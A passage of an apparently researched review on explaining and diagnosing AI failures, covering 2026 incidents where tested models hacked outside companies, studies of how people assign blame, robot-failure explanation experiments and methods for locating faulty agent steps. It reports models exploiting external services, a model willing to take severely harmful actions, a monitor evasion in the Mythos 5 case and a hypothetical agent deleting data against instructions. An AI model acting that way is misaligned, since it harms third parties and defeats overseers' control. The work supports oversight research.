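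Meta's explanation was the shortest. In the statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given a Meta model internet access. The model had then exploited a flaw in another company's service, much as in the earlier cases. The published extracts do not mention Meta's own monitoring, the model's instructions or its training. Meta said it was still investigating, which may excuse some of these omissions. Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) said misconfigurations with testing partners were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and called for federal testing standards and disclosure rules.

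| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, later | Irregular | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in the test environment | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Gaps in monitoring | Named | Named | Named | Named | Background |
| The models' behaviour | Named | Named, but secondary | Named as a central problem | Background | Background |
| Training | Named as a possible cause | Background | Examined, with no single root cause found | Background | Background |

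All five accounts name a weakness in the test environment, perhaps partly because such weaknesses are quick to confirm. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting its review and published an explanation within a week, but needed at least another month to reassess the models' behaviour. If a law requires a report within 15 days but no later report, investigators will tend to report the kinds of causes they can find in that time.

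### Does a long list let everyone off?

People who prefer to select causes have two complaints about complete lists. One is that the important conditions get lost among the others. OpenAI's technical report runs to 37 pages and the METR and Redwood analysis to 91, so most people will learn about the incident from somebody's summary. OpenAI's summary mostly discusses causes under two headings, the models' misalignment and the missing safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened with the missed warnings. Both are reasonable readings of the same events, but someone still had to select causes after the long report was published, and journalists did some of that selecting.

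The other complaint is that if twenty things caused a failure, nobody is responsible for it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five relevant online experiments. Participants in the UK and the US read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could rate both highly.

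The first experiment had 50 participants. The user told the AI to make money, and the AI decided to do it by hacking. Participants rated the AI 80 as a cause and the user 42, and blamed the AI more too, by 78 to 45. The second experiment repeated this story and added two others, with just over 50 people reading each:

| What happened | AI as a cause | User as a cause | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
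|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack accounts | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

In all three stories the AI carried out the hacking, but participants gave higher ratings to whoever had decided on it. The third experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. When an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, participants rated the human over 90 as a cause and the AI under 30. When the AI explicitly ordered the hacking and the human obeyed, participants still blamed the human more than the AI.

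The fourth experiment, with 159 people in the analysis, added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped security tests that might have predicted the hacking. Participants rated the developer about as highly as the AI as a cause. Ratings of the AI barely changed from the second experiment, but ratings of the user fell significantly, even though the user in the new story had the additional fault of leaving the AI unsupervised.

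The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, with 80 people reading each version. When the user had asked only for money, the division lowered the user's rating as a cause from 51 to 25 and the user's blame rating from 50 to 28. The language model and the tool still scored 69 and 78 as causes. When the user had ordered the hacking, dividing the AI had little effect on anyone's ratings.

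Longer lists do reduce blame, but mostly for people who did little wrong. A user who ordered a crime kept nearly all of the blame, and the AI and its developer still received high blame ratings in the longer stories. This is some evidence against the claim that a full list excuses everyone.

The results also suggest a danger in naming only one cause. Participants treated a careless developer as a major cause when the story mentioned one, but they had no chance to do so when it didn't. Similarly, if a company attributes an incident only to its testing partner, readers may not consider whether the company's own monitoring and training contributed.

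These conclusions are tentative because Carro and Lagnado varied the stories, not the length of an explanation of one fixed incident. In the fourth and fifth experiments, they compared the new ratings with those from a separate group in the second experiment, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change. The stories were also short, and people may not spread responsibility across two or three named parties in the same way as across dozens of conditions in a technical report.

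### A full record with a ranked summary

One compromise is to record every condition that investigators find and begin the record with a short summary ranking the most important ones. Busy readers get a usable answer, and anyone who doubts the ranking can check the full record.

The main advantage is that people can correct a bad ranking later. Anthropic could revise its July judgement because it still had the transcripts, and it has published the transcript from its most serious incident so that others can check the analysis. If it had kept only the July summary, the misconfiguration might have remained the official explanation. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stores inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a developer may need to extend the storage period as soon as an investigation begins.

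A ranking also depends on its purpose. The open internet connection should probably come first in a ranking of what would have prevented the 2026 incidents involving Irregular, but the models' behaviour should rank higher when the aim is to identify what could cause trouble in the next test. The models may behave the same way elsewhere, even if one testing company corrects its settings. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 scenario and found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models did so in about 30%.

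The summary should therefore state how it ranks the conditions. It might need more than one ranking if its readers can change different conditions. In the deletion example, one reader might be able to fix the labels while another can only retrain the agent.

Where possible, the ranking should rely on tests, such as the one behind OpenAI's finding about the ChatGPT instructions and software. But even a measured effect may not hold in another incident. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to detect sabotage and recklessness would have caught two of its three main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

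Summaries would also be more useful if they distinguished between conditions that investigators ruled out, conditions they examined without reaching a conclusion, and conditions they never examined. Anthropic looked in its training for the source of the biased reasoning and said it had found no single root cause. The published parts of Meta's statement don't mention training, so readers can't tell whether anyone examined it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification system that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", which is a simple way to record some of this uncertainty.

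A harder problem is that the company responsible for a failure usually writes both the summary and the record. It can rank an embarrassing condition too low without saying anything false. Few readers will check the ranking against the record, and often they can't, because private data and security concerns prevent the company from publishing all of it. The compromise therefore needs an independent investigator who can read the unredacted material, choose which dates to examine and publish a different ranking. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR that partly meets this need. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and confidential conversations with staff.

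## Which explanations help people find and fix a failure

To test whether an explanation helps an overseer, researchers give groups of people different explanations of the same failures, then measure who finds the cause and who chooses a repair that works. Most of these experiments use household robots, probably because anyone can understand a robot that fails to pick up a carton of milk. A few use other AI systems, including coding agents.

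### Naming the cause rather than the symptom

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a robot that had to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, such as the object being missing, out of view or too far away. The researchers combined these with five objects to make 30 failures, each with one cause and one remedy.

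Participants first watched three successful runs. They then saw six failures without any explanation and had to identify the cause and suggest a remedy for each one, which gave the researchers a starting score. Finally, they did the same for 12 new failures, this time with whatever explanation their group received. When another object blocked the robot's view, the five groups read roughly this:

| Group | Explanation |
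|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and context | The robot could not find the object because something was hiding it. |
| Failed action and history | The robot finished scanning the objects nearby but could not find the right one. |
| Failed action, context and history | The robot finished scanning the objects nearby but could not find the right one because something was hiding it. |

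The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who had answered everything correctly before seeing an explanation. The remaining 70 were in groups of 13 to 15. The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score improved. F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

Context made the clearest difference. People who read about the robot's surroundings improved more at finding the cause than people who read only about its actions (p = 0.014) or read no explanation (p = 0.001). Das and colleagues don't report standardised effect sizes, but for groups of this size the p-values imply large gaps of roughly 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. For choosing the remedy, the gap between context and no explanation was about 1.0 standard deviations (p = 0.007).

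There is weaker evidence for including history, meaning the robot's last successful action. People who read about it improved more than people who read nothing, but half of them had also read about the surroundings, which could account for the gain. The researchers report no significant difference between explanations that included the history and those that left it out.

Explanations with both context and history helped people find the cause of visible failures and of internal ones, where a fault in the robot's hardware or software doesn't show in the picture. These explanations helped people choose a remedy significantly better than no explanation did only when the failure was internal.

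The researchers had written these explanations by hand, already knowing the cause. In a second experiment, with 41 people in the analysis, a neural network generated some of the explanations. It was trained on 60 kitchen simulations and then tested on 12 failures in an office with different objects. Across ten trained versions, its wording matched the correct wording about 82% of the time. People who read the network's explanations improved much more at finding causes than people who read no explanation (p < 0.001), and about as much as people who read the handwritten ones (p = 0.97). For remedies, their advantage over people who read no explanation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

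This result may overstate how well the network performs, because Das and colleagues picked the version that did best on the 12 office failures and then showed participants those same failures. With only 12 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of explanation.

Both experiments support naming a cause instead of a symptom. An engineer who hears that the agent deleted live data because the label was missing should do better than one who hears only that it deleted live data. But the experiments can't show which cause to name when a failure has several, because every failure in them had only one.

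### Relevant facts and complete lists

*Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021) came closer to testing selection. Its software takes a picture of a cluttered room and identifies the objects' properties and how they relate to each other, for instance that a vase is fragile or that a credit card is under a newspaper. An average picture contains 13 objects and about 30 spatial relations.

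If the robot can't pick up the card, the software can list every relation that involves the card, or only those that best describe the cause of the failure. To choose these, it compares relations two at a time and predicts which is more relevant, allowing for ties.

The analysis included 90 people, 15 in each of six groups. One group received no explanation, and another received the context-based explanations from the earlier study. The other four groups received full lists or ranked explanations, based either on perfect information about the scene or on what the software had detected. As before, participants diagnosed one set of failures without help and another set with it.

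Across all failures combined, ranked explanations improved people's ability to find the cause more than full lists, context-based explanations or no explanation did (p < 0.001 for every comparison). This was true even when the software generated the explanation automatically.

The experiment supports removing irrelevant facts from explanations, but it doesn't show that short explanations are better than ones that report every contributing condition. Most of the extra relations in the full lists had nothing to do with the failure. If the card was also near a lamp, the list included the lamp, which is like telling the engineers that the agent deleted their data on 29 February. Someone who wants to report every contributing condition would leave that out too.

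When a failure had more than one spatial cause, only the ranked explanations based on perfect information significantly improved people's ability to find the causes. These explanations were short because they left out irrelevant relations, but they could still include every contributing one because the ranking allows ties. The software's own ranked explanations did not help significantly with these failures, apparently because the software had trouble detecting several causes in one scene.

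The older context-based explanations sometimes seemed to do harm because they could describe only a few spatial causes. When the real problem was a property of the object, such as being fragile, they could not name it, and Das and Chernova report that they made people's understanding of such failures worse. An explanation that always names the most likely cause on a fixed list may therefore be worse than none when the true cause is not on the list.

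The ranking also depended on the researchers' knowledge of each failure, which they used to label the relevant relations for training. An engineer investigating a new kind of failure doesn't have those labels.

### How much detail to repeat

In most of these experiments, people chose answers on a screen. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) had people fix the failures themselves. In each of four rounds, a participant put four objects on a table, and a real robot tried to move them to a shelf. It failed with nine of the 16 objects because they didn't fit its gripper, were too heavy to carry, or belonged on a part of the shelf it couldn't reach.

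After each failure, the robot explained the problem aloud and asked for help. When it couldn't reach the shelf, the three levels of detail were:

- **Low.** The robot said that it couldn't place the object and asked the person to do it.
- **Medium.** It added that the destination was out of reach.
- **High.** It also mentioned that it could carry the object, and asked the person to put it on the part of the shelf that it couldn't reach.

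The analysis covered 55 people. In the first round, the explanation's level of detail hardly mattered when the robot failed to pick something up, because people could see what was wrong and handed it the object. Detail mattered much more when the robot couldn't reach the shelf. Two of the 11 people who heard the low-detail explanation put the object in the right place, compared with 20 of the 33 who heard the high-detail one. The rest may have understood that the robot needed help but chosen the wrong shelf.

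The high-detail version in that comparison included both a fuller account of the failure and a clearer instruction, so people may have succeeded because they knew where to put the object rather than why the robot had stopped.

When objects were too heavy, explanations with medium detail worked worst. Six of 11 people solved the problem with medium detail, compared with nine of 11 with low detail and 32 of 33 with high detail. People who heard the medium explanation also took longer than either of the other groups. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can get in the way if it doesn't point to a solution. They may be right, but only three more people succeeded with low detail than with medium.

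The study mainly tested whether a robot should keep giving explanations at the same level of detail. Three groups heard the same level in every round. Two others started with high detail. One of these dropped to low detail in the second round and stayed there, and the other went to medium, then low, then no spoken explanation.

In each of the last two rounds, 18% of the people who had always heard low-detail explanations solved the out-of-reach failures, compared with 73% of those who had always heard high-detail ones. In the groups whose explanations became less detailed over time, between 18% and 64% did. Khanna and colleagues conclude that decreasing the detail works about as well as keeping it high. But with only 11 people in each group, their tests could easily have missed a real difference, and several of the scores for decreasing detail are well below 73%. Khanna and colleagues also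 report that one group's performance fell when it stopped hearing explanations altogether.

An engineer who has handled several deletions could therefore probably manage with a shorter alert than an engineer handling her first. Cutting the explanation entirely seems riskier, especially if the correct repair isn't obvious from the log.

### What people ask for

Another way to choose an explanation is to ask people what they want. For *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) showed 372 people a video of a robot that failed to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the participants didn't know that. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions, it also shook its head.

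People wanted a spoken explanation in every version. The robot's gestures mostly confused them, and some took its headshake as disobedience. They wanted to know why the robot had failed, but also why it had refused or kept moving its arm.

The researchers then sorted people's reasons for wanting an explanation. About 26% wanted one because the robot had not done what they expected. Another 22% wanted to know whether the robot could do the task and would do it correctly, and 14% wanted to understand the robot better. Only 12% mentioned fixing the robot or getting help for it, and 6% mentioned correcting their own request.

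The most common reason supports the contrastive view, since these people were comparing the failure with the success they had expected. But relatively few of them had a repair in mind, so an explanation that satisfies most people may not help someone fix the robot. In Khanna and colleagues' first round, participants were about equally satisfied at every level of detail, even though their success in fixing some failures differed greatly.

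### Selecting for relevance, abnormality or changeability

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, describe three goals that AI explanations could have:

- **Relevance** puts first the reasons that the reader considers important to the task. Someone judging whether a film review is positive would see words such as "excellent" before words such as "this".
- **Abnormality** puts first the reasons that the reader would find surprising. An engineer debugging a model would see the features that she thinks it should not have used.
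- **Changeability** puts first the reasons that the reader can do something about. A rejected loan applicant would hear about her frequent credit inquiries before her income, which is harder to change.

Whether a condition counts as abnormal here depends on what the reader expects, as well as on how often the condition occurs and which rules it breaks. The coding agent's guess is not rare, but it would surprise an engineer who believed the agent always asked, so by this definition it would go near the top of an explanation written for her.

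Lai and colleagues tested only relevance. Participants judged 20 film reviews with help from an AI model. The researchers had trained the model on just 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and they chose reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. Each explanation highlighted the ten words that contributed most to the model's answer. In the selective versions, a second model predicted which of those words the reader would consider irrelevant and turned them grey.

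The first experiment had 118 participants. One group saw ordinary explanations. A second group first wrote down the words they thought were important in ten sample reviews, and a third marked which of the model's highlighted words they agreed with. The selective explanations based on this input had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or on over-reliance, how often people agreed with the model when it was wrong (p = 0.06). The group that wrote its own words did slightly worse than the others. Its members supplied only about 11 words each, nearly all of them positive, so the software sometimes greyed out useful words such as "best".

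The second experiment, with 161 participants, pooled the opinions of people who had marked the model's words. For the two groups that saw randomly chosen reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 75% to 82% and lowered over-reliance from 44% to 32%. Two other groups saw the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first experiment, and selection again had no significant effect.

Lai and colleagues give more weight to the random reviews because most mistakes on the fixed set came from two reviews. This reasonably explains the difference, but it also means the benefit depends on which cases people see, and an overseer can't choose which failures happen.

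The results also depend on the task. For one positive review, the model counted "this" and "to" as negative words. Greying out such words helps someone judging the review, because they don't show whether the reviewer liked the film. A developer repairing the model needs to see them, because the model's reliance on them is the fault. Lai and colleagues recommend abnormality for debugging, and they kept the irrelevant words visible in grey partly so that readers could see what the model had used.

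### Contrasting an answer with a likely mistake

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of selection in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

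The AI suggested pilates for Natalie. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation started from resistance training, which many people would choose for her, and covered only the difference between the two, that pilates is better for flexibility. The researchers trained a model on earlier participants' answers to predict what people would choose, and GPT-4 then turned the differences into prose.

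Two other groups received contrasts with different foils. For one group, the foil was an exercise the software picked at random. The other group chose an exercise before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the explanation compared the suggestion with their choice. A fifth group had no AI.

Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 questions with their group's form of help, then five more alone. The last five measured what people had learned, after an adjustment for their scores on the first five:

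| Explanation | Correct answers afterwards, without AI | Agreement with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned more from explanations that drew a contrast with a predicted mistake than from one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The effect was modest, at 0.35 standard deviations, or about 0.4 more correct answers out of five. While the AI was helping them, the two groups were about equally accurate (56% and 58%), compared with 31% for people with no AI.

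The choice of foil seemed to matter, but the evidence is weaker. Using a predicted mistake as the foil had only a marginally significant advantage over using a random choice (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise usually suited the person in some way, so it was still a fairly sensible foil.

The people who saw their own choice as the foil did not score significantly differently from the one-sided group or the predicted-mistake group, although they should have learned the most if a foil works best when it matches what the reader was thinking. One possible reason is that when they agreed with the AI, there was nothing to contrast, so they received a one-sided explanation. They also felt less competent and less free to make their own decisions than people who saw a predicted mistake, perhaps because the AI kept correcting them.

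An incident report could borrow the method by starting with the wrong diagnosis that most readers would make. If engineers usually suspect write access, a report on the deletion could explain why the missing label is a better place to start. This might prepare them to diagnose the next failure without help. But nobody in the experiment was diagnosing a failure, and the researchers measured learning only immediately afterwards.

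### When the AI is wrong

The same experiment shows why learning more is not enough. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions. On those four, people with AI help answered correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. None of the contrastive explanations significantly reduced over-reliance.

The 58% figures are hard to interpret by themselves because, when the AI was wrong, the researchers had it suggest the mistake that people were most likely to make anyway. Some participants who "followed" the AI would therefore have given the same answer without it. But the fall from 29% to 14% shows that the AI also misled people.

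The contrasts could hardly have helped on these questions, because the foil was wrong too. Readers saw reasons to prefer the AI's bad exercise over another bad one. Buçinca and colleagues propose testing foils that are better than the AI's suggestion. They also cite an experiment on fact-checking with language models, in which showing people evidence both for and against a claim reduced their over-reliance on wrong answers.

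Lai and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For the randomly chosen reviews that the model got wrong, greying out irrelevant words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 36% to 44%. Readers saw more evidence against the model's answer and followed that answer less often. But more evidence is not always enough. The share also rose for the fixed set of reviews, where over-reliance did not fall significantly.

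An explanation of a failure can mislead people in the same way if its diagnosis is wrong. A report could make this less likely by including evidence against its diagnosis. For example, a report that attributes the deletion to the missing label could add that just over half of the runs without a label end safely, so something else must also have gone wrong.

### The missing test of abnormality

None of these experiments varies how abnormal the cited condition is while keeping the rest of the explanation the same. The psychology experiments on causal judgment varied abnormality, but they measured what people called a cause, not whether they could repair a failure. The robot experiments measured repair, but the explanations differed in whether they gave a cause, how many facts they included or how clearly they asked for help.

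In a simple experiment, two groups of engineers could read the same log of the deletion, followed by a single true sentence about its cause. One group would read that the missing label caused the deletion, and the other would read that the guess did. The researchers could tell half of each group that labels are missing in 2% of runs and the other half that they are missing in 50%. Each engineer would then propose a repair, and the researchers would run the agent many times with each repair to count the deletions it prevented and the safe runs it disturbed.

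If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, engineers who read about the label should find less disruptive repairs, and this advantage should shrink when missing labels are as common as guesses. But engineers may notice a rare condition in the log without help, and would then gain more from reading about the common one.

### From volunteers to professional overseers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, often by design. Das and colleagues removed people who could already diagnose every failure, and Das and Chernova removed three people for the same reason. The excluded people were probably the most similar to professional overseers, but they had no room to improve on these tests. The large effects in the robot experiments therefore apply to people who needed help diagnosing failures.

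Professionals would presumably gain less from explanations of failures they can diagnose by looking. The results for internal faults may transfer to them better, because experts can't see a robot's software fault in a picture of a kitchen either. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that experts and laypeople often rely on AI in similar ways, but they don't know whether experts would learn as much from contrasts. Lai and colleagues review studies in which explanations helped data scientists debug models and auditors detect bias, and others in which ordinary users found explanations distracting and slow.

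Scripted failures are also easier than real ones. In the robot experiments, participants always knew that something had gone wrong, whereas the people who oversaw agents in *Looks Fine to Me* had to notice defects themselves. The robot researchers knew the true cause and the correct remedy in advance, so they could write accurate explanations and mark the answers. Their explanations also often came close to stating the answer. Someone who reads that an object is hidden can easily work out why the robot couldn't find it. A professional usually has to check whether an explanation is correct.

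*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) used more realistic material. Its tool, built after an analysis of 32 real failures, turns a coding agent's log into a diagram of the run, a written explanation and a list of recommended actions. In a test with 20 people, half of them technical, participants identified the root cause 89% of the time with the tool and 42% with the raw log. With the tool, they also understood the failure 2.8 times as fast and proposed better fixes. The tool also did better than explanations from a general-purpose language model.

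The improvement is large, but the test was small. Readers also get a diagram, an explanation and a recommendation together, so any of them may be responsible for the improvement. The tool puts only 82% of failures in the right category. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 6.1 out of 7, which is good when the tool is right but could make its mistakes harder to catch.

Researchers could also observe professionals during their normal work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, points out that earlier studies mostly examined the agents' internal steps or what happened to their code, and left out how developers correct an agent while it works. Records of those corrections could show which information developers act on when a real failure interrupts them. Researchers would still need experiments to find out what the same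 developers would have done with a different explanation.

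## Finding the step that made an AI agent fail

In the robot experiments, the researchers already knew what had caused each failure. When a real agent fails, somebody first has to find the cause in a log that may contain more than a hundred steps. An agent built on a language model searches the web, runs code or writes to other agents one step at a time, and each step builds on earlier ones. A mistake near the start may do no visible harm until the end.

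Failure attribution is the search for the step that made an agent fail. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate it, mostly by using another language model to pick one step and, if several agents worked together, the agent that took it.

### Two mistakes in one run

Suppose the engineers now tell the clean-up agent to ask a database's owner before deleting it. One night it does the following:

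1. It lists the company's databases.
2. It looks for unused ones but searches only the last month of query logs, so it misses a database that the accountants query once a quarter.
3. It puts that database on its deletion list.
4. It deletes the database without asking the accountants.

Correcting step 4 would have saved the accountants' data, because they would have refused. Correcting step 2 would also have saved it, because a search of the past year would have kept the database off the list.

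Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake like either of these a decisive error. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Write τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ for the run we get by replacing agent i's mistaken action at step t with a correct one. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

This is the but-for test applied to a step, and like that test, it can identify several causes. Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest such step as the principal cause, and much of the later work does the same. In this run, that is step 2.

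Later mistakes often follow from earlier ones, as when one agent assumes a price and the next calculates with it, which is a good reason to prefer the earliest error. But the short search did not cause the agent to skip the accountants. The agent would have broken its instructions at step 4 even if it had searched ten years of logs.

"Earliest" is therefore a rule for selecting causes, like "most abnormal", and the two rules can select different steps. Suppose the agent searches only one month in 50% of runs, and nobody has told it to search further. In 10% of runs, it skips the owner's approval at step 4, against its instructions. Step 4 is then the more abnormal mistake. It may also be the better one to fix, because software that blocks deletions without the owner's approval would change fewer runs than a longer search would, and would also protect databases that the agent misjudges for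 other reasons.

The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents act correctly from then on. Taken literally, this assumption makes nearly every mistake decisive, because correcting even a slip the agent soon fixed itself would be followed by a perfect run.

### How experts labelled 184 failures

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from the logs of 184 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to answer questions that mostly required web searches or other tools. Software assembled the teams for 126 of the attempts, and those logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a system of five agents that researchers designed by hand, and have 5 to 130 steps.

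Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent most responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason, and noted whether they were unsure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or just under half an hour per failure.

The experts read the logs and sometimes visited the websites the agents had used. Their procedure did not include rerunning the agents with a corrected step. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts picked the most severe one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective. The most severe mistake also may not be the earliest decisive one. A high benchmark score therefore shows agreement with the experts, which is weaker evidence than a rerun that succeeds after the step is corrected.

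### Letting a language model judge the log

The first tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error.

Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. But it named the right step only 8.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing (11.6%). Reading step by step was best at finding the step, at 14.2%, but worse at naming the agent. The 53.5% and 14.2% that later papers often quote therefore come from different methods.

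All three methods scored close to zero on the longest logs, but they correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. An engineer deciding which agent to improve could use that result, even though the methods were unreliable on any single run.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Broke the System?* that judges often wrongly blame agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier errors first become visible there. These agents are also among the most common true sources of failure, so the bias is hard to spot from the totals. For the deleted database, a judge with this bias might name step 4 only because the data disappeared there.

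Xia and colleagues try to correct such errors by having three more model judges review the first one's answer. Their method combines the reviewers' votes, giving more weight to those with higher reported confidence, and the researchers then train the first judge on the results. With a small model, this raised accuracy at finding the step in the short logs from 19% to 38%. They tested it on only 40% of the benchmark, having used most of the rest for training, so the score isn't comparable with results for all the logs.

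### Tracing errors through a graph

A log lists steps in order, but step 9 may depend on step 3 and have nothing to do with step 8. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, therefore turn the log into a graph before looking for the error. Their system, CHIEF, works as follows:

1. A language model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and got back.
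2. The system links subtasks, agents and steps according to how they depended on one another.
3. The model writes a standard for each subtask, including its goal and the evidence that the agents should have checked.
4. Working backwards from the end, the system marks subtasks that fell short of their standards, then the agents and steps within them that went wrong.
5. It removes steps that only passed on an earlier error, and errors that a later step put right.

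On the short logs, removing the written standards and the backward search that uses them lowers accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure from 52% to 27%.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph, linking two steps only if a language model judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then picks a suspect step, examines the steps linked to it, and estimates how much closer each correction would bring the run to the right answer. Both papers describe their systems' reasoning as causal or counterfactual, but the systems use a model to predict what would have changed instead of rerunning the agents.

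The table compares the methods' step accuracy when they are given the correct answer to the original question. FAMAS is a 2025 method that repeats the task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs.

| Method | 126 short logs | 58 Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |
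| Wang and colleagues' DCFA | 53.2% | 24.1% |

The best score for short logs has doubled since the first tests. Better models explain some of this, but probably not most of it. With DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, the old step-by-step method reached 27% on the short logs and DCFA reached 53%. DCFA's figures are its best results from six models, and its averages were 45% on the short logs and 21% on the Magentic-One logs. CHIEF's lead over DCFA on the Magentic-One logs is three logs out of 58. The papers used models released by 2025, so newer ones may do better.

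FAMAS still does best on the Magentic-One logs, but it uses about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as CHIEF. Repeating a task also gives information that a single log can't, such as how often the agent makes the same mistake and still succeeds.

When no single correction would fully fix a failed run, DCFA departs from the earliest-error rule and selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one log, the agents had to find a missing character in a short program. The web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the planning agent passed them on at step 9, and a third agent invented an answer from them at step 12. DCFA selects step 12, and its developers report that this is the correct answer. But if every step after a correction went right, as Zhang and colleagues assume, complete definitions at step 8 would presumably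 have been enough to fix the run.

The two papers differ partly because DCFA corrects the steps up to a certain point and leaves the later ones unchanged. In the clean-up run, correcting step 2 this way would not save the database, because step 4 would still delete it.

### Replacing a step and rerunning the rest

A more direct test is to change a step and let the agent continue. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model suggest three corrected versions of each step. Their system puts each version into the run and works out what would follow. The step scores 1 if at least one version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several versions work, the system keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

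The researchers tested the method on school mathematics, short Python programs, hard web-search questions and medical questions that required browsing. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%. This rate is approximate because the paper's count of failed Python programs doesn't fit its totals. The rate ranged from 52% for mathematics to 22% for the hard searches, where the agent had often failed to find the information it needed. In most repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1.

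Those results need some caution because the system could rerun only the Python programs. For the web questions, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each set of web questions by hand and confirmed 91% of the hard-search repairs and 86% of the medical ones.

The prompt for writing repairs also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate on the hard searches from 22% to about 1%. Most of those repairs therefore seem to have depended on the answer, which an engineer investigating a real failure may not have.

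A score of 0 is also ambiguous. The step may be harmless, or the model may not have thought of the right correction.

Finding the step that caused a failure may be unnecessary if the only aim is to get a working result. On the Python programs, Self-Refine, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80% of failures, while CausalFlow repaired 41%. CausalFlow's edits were smaller, which makes it easier to see what had been wrong.

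### Resampling a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the agent's own randomness instead of written corrections. The method returns to a step, lets the same agent decide again, and runs everything after that step many times. If the failure becomes much rarer, the outcome depended on what happened from that step onwards.

Suppose that in the clean-up run, steps 1 and 3 always go the same way when repeated, while the mistakes at steps 2 and 4 occur at their usual rates of 50% and 10%. Resampling from step 2 gives a failure rate of 0.50 × 0.10 = 5%. Resampling from step 4 gives 10%, because the short search at step 2 has already happened.

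Resampling from step 1 also gives 5%, even though step 1 was harmless, because the agent then redoes steps 2 and 4 as well. The size of the drop therefore can't identify the cause. Shah solves this by naming the *latest* step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference. Here that is step 4, and after it the agent is committed to the outcome. This rule is nearly the reverse of the earliest-error rule.

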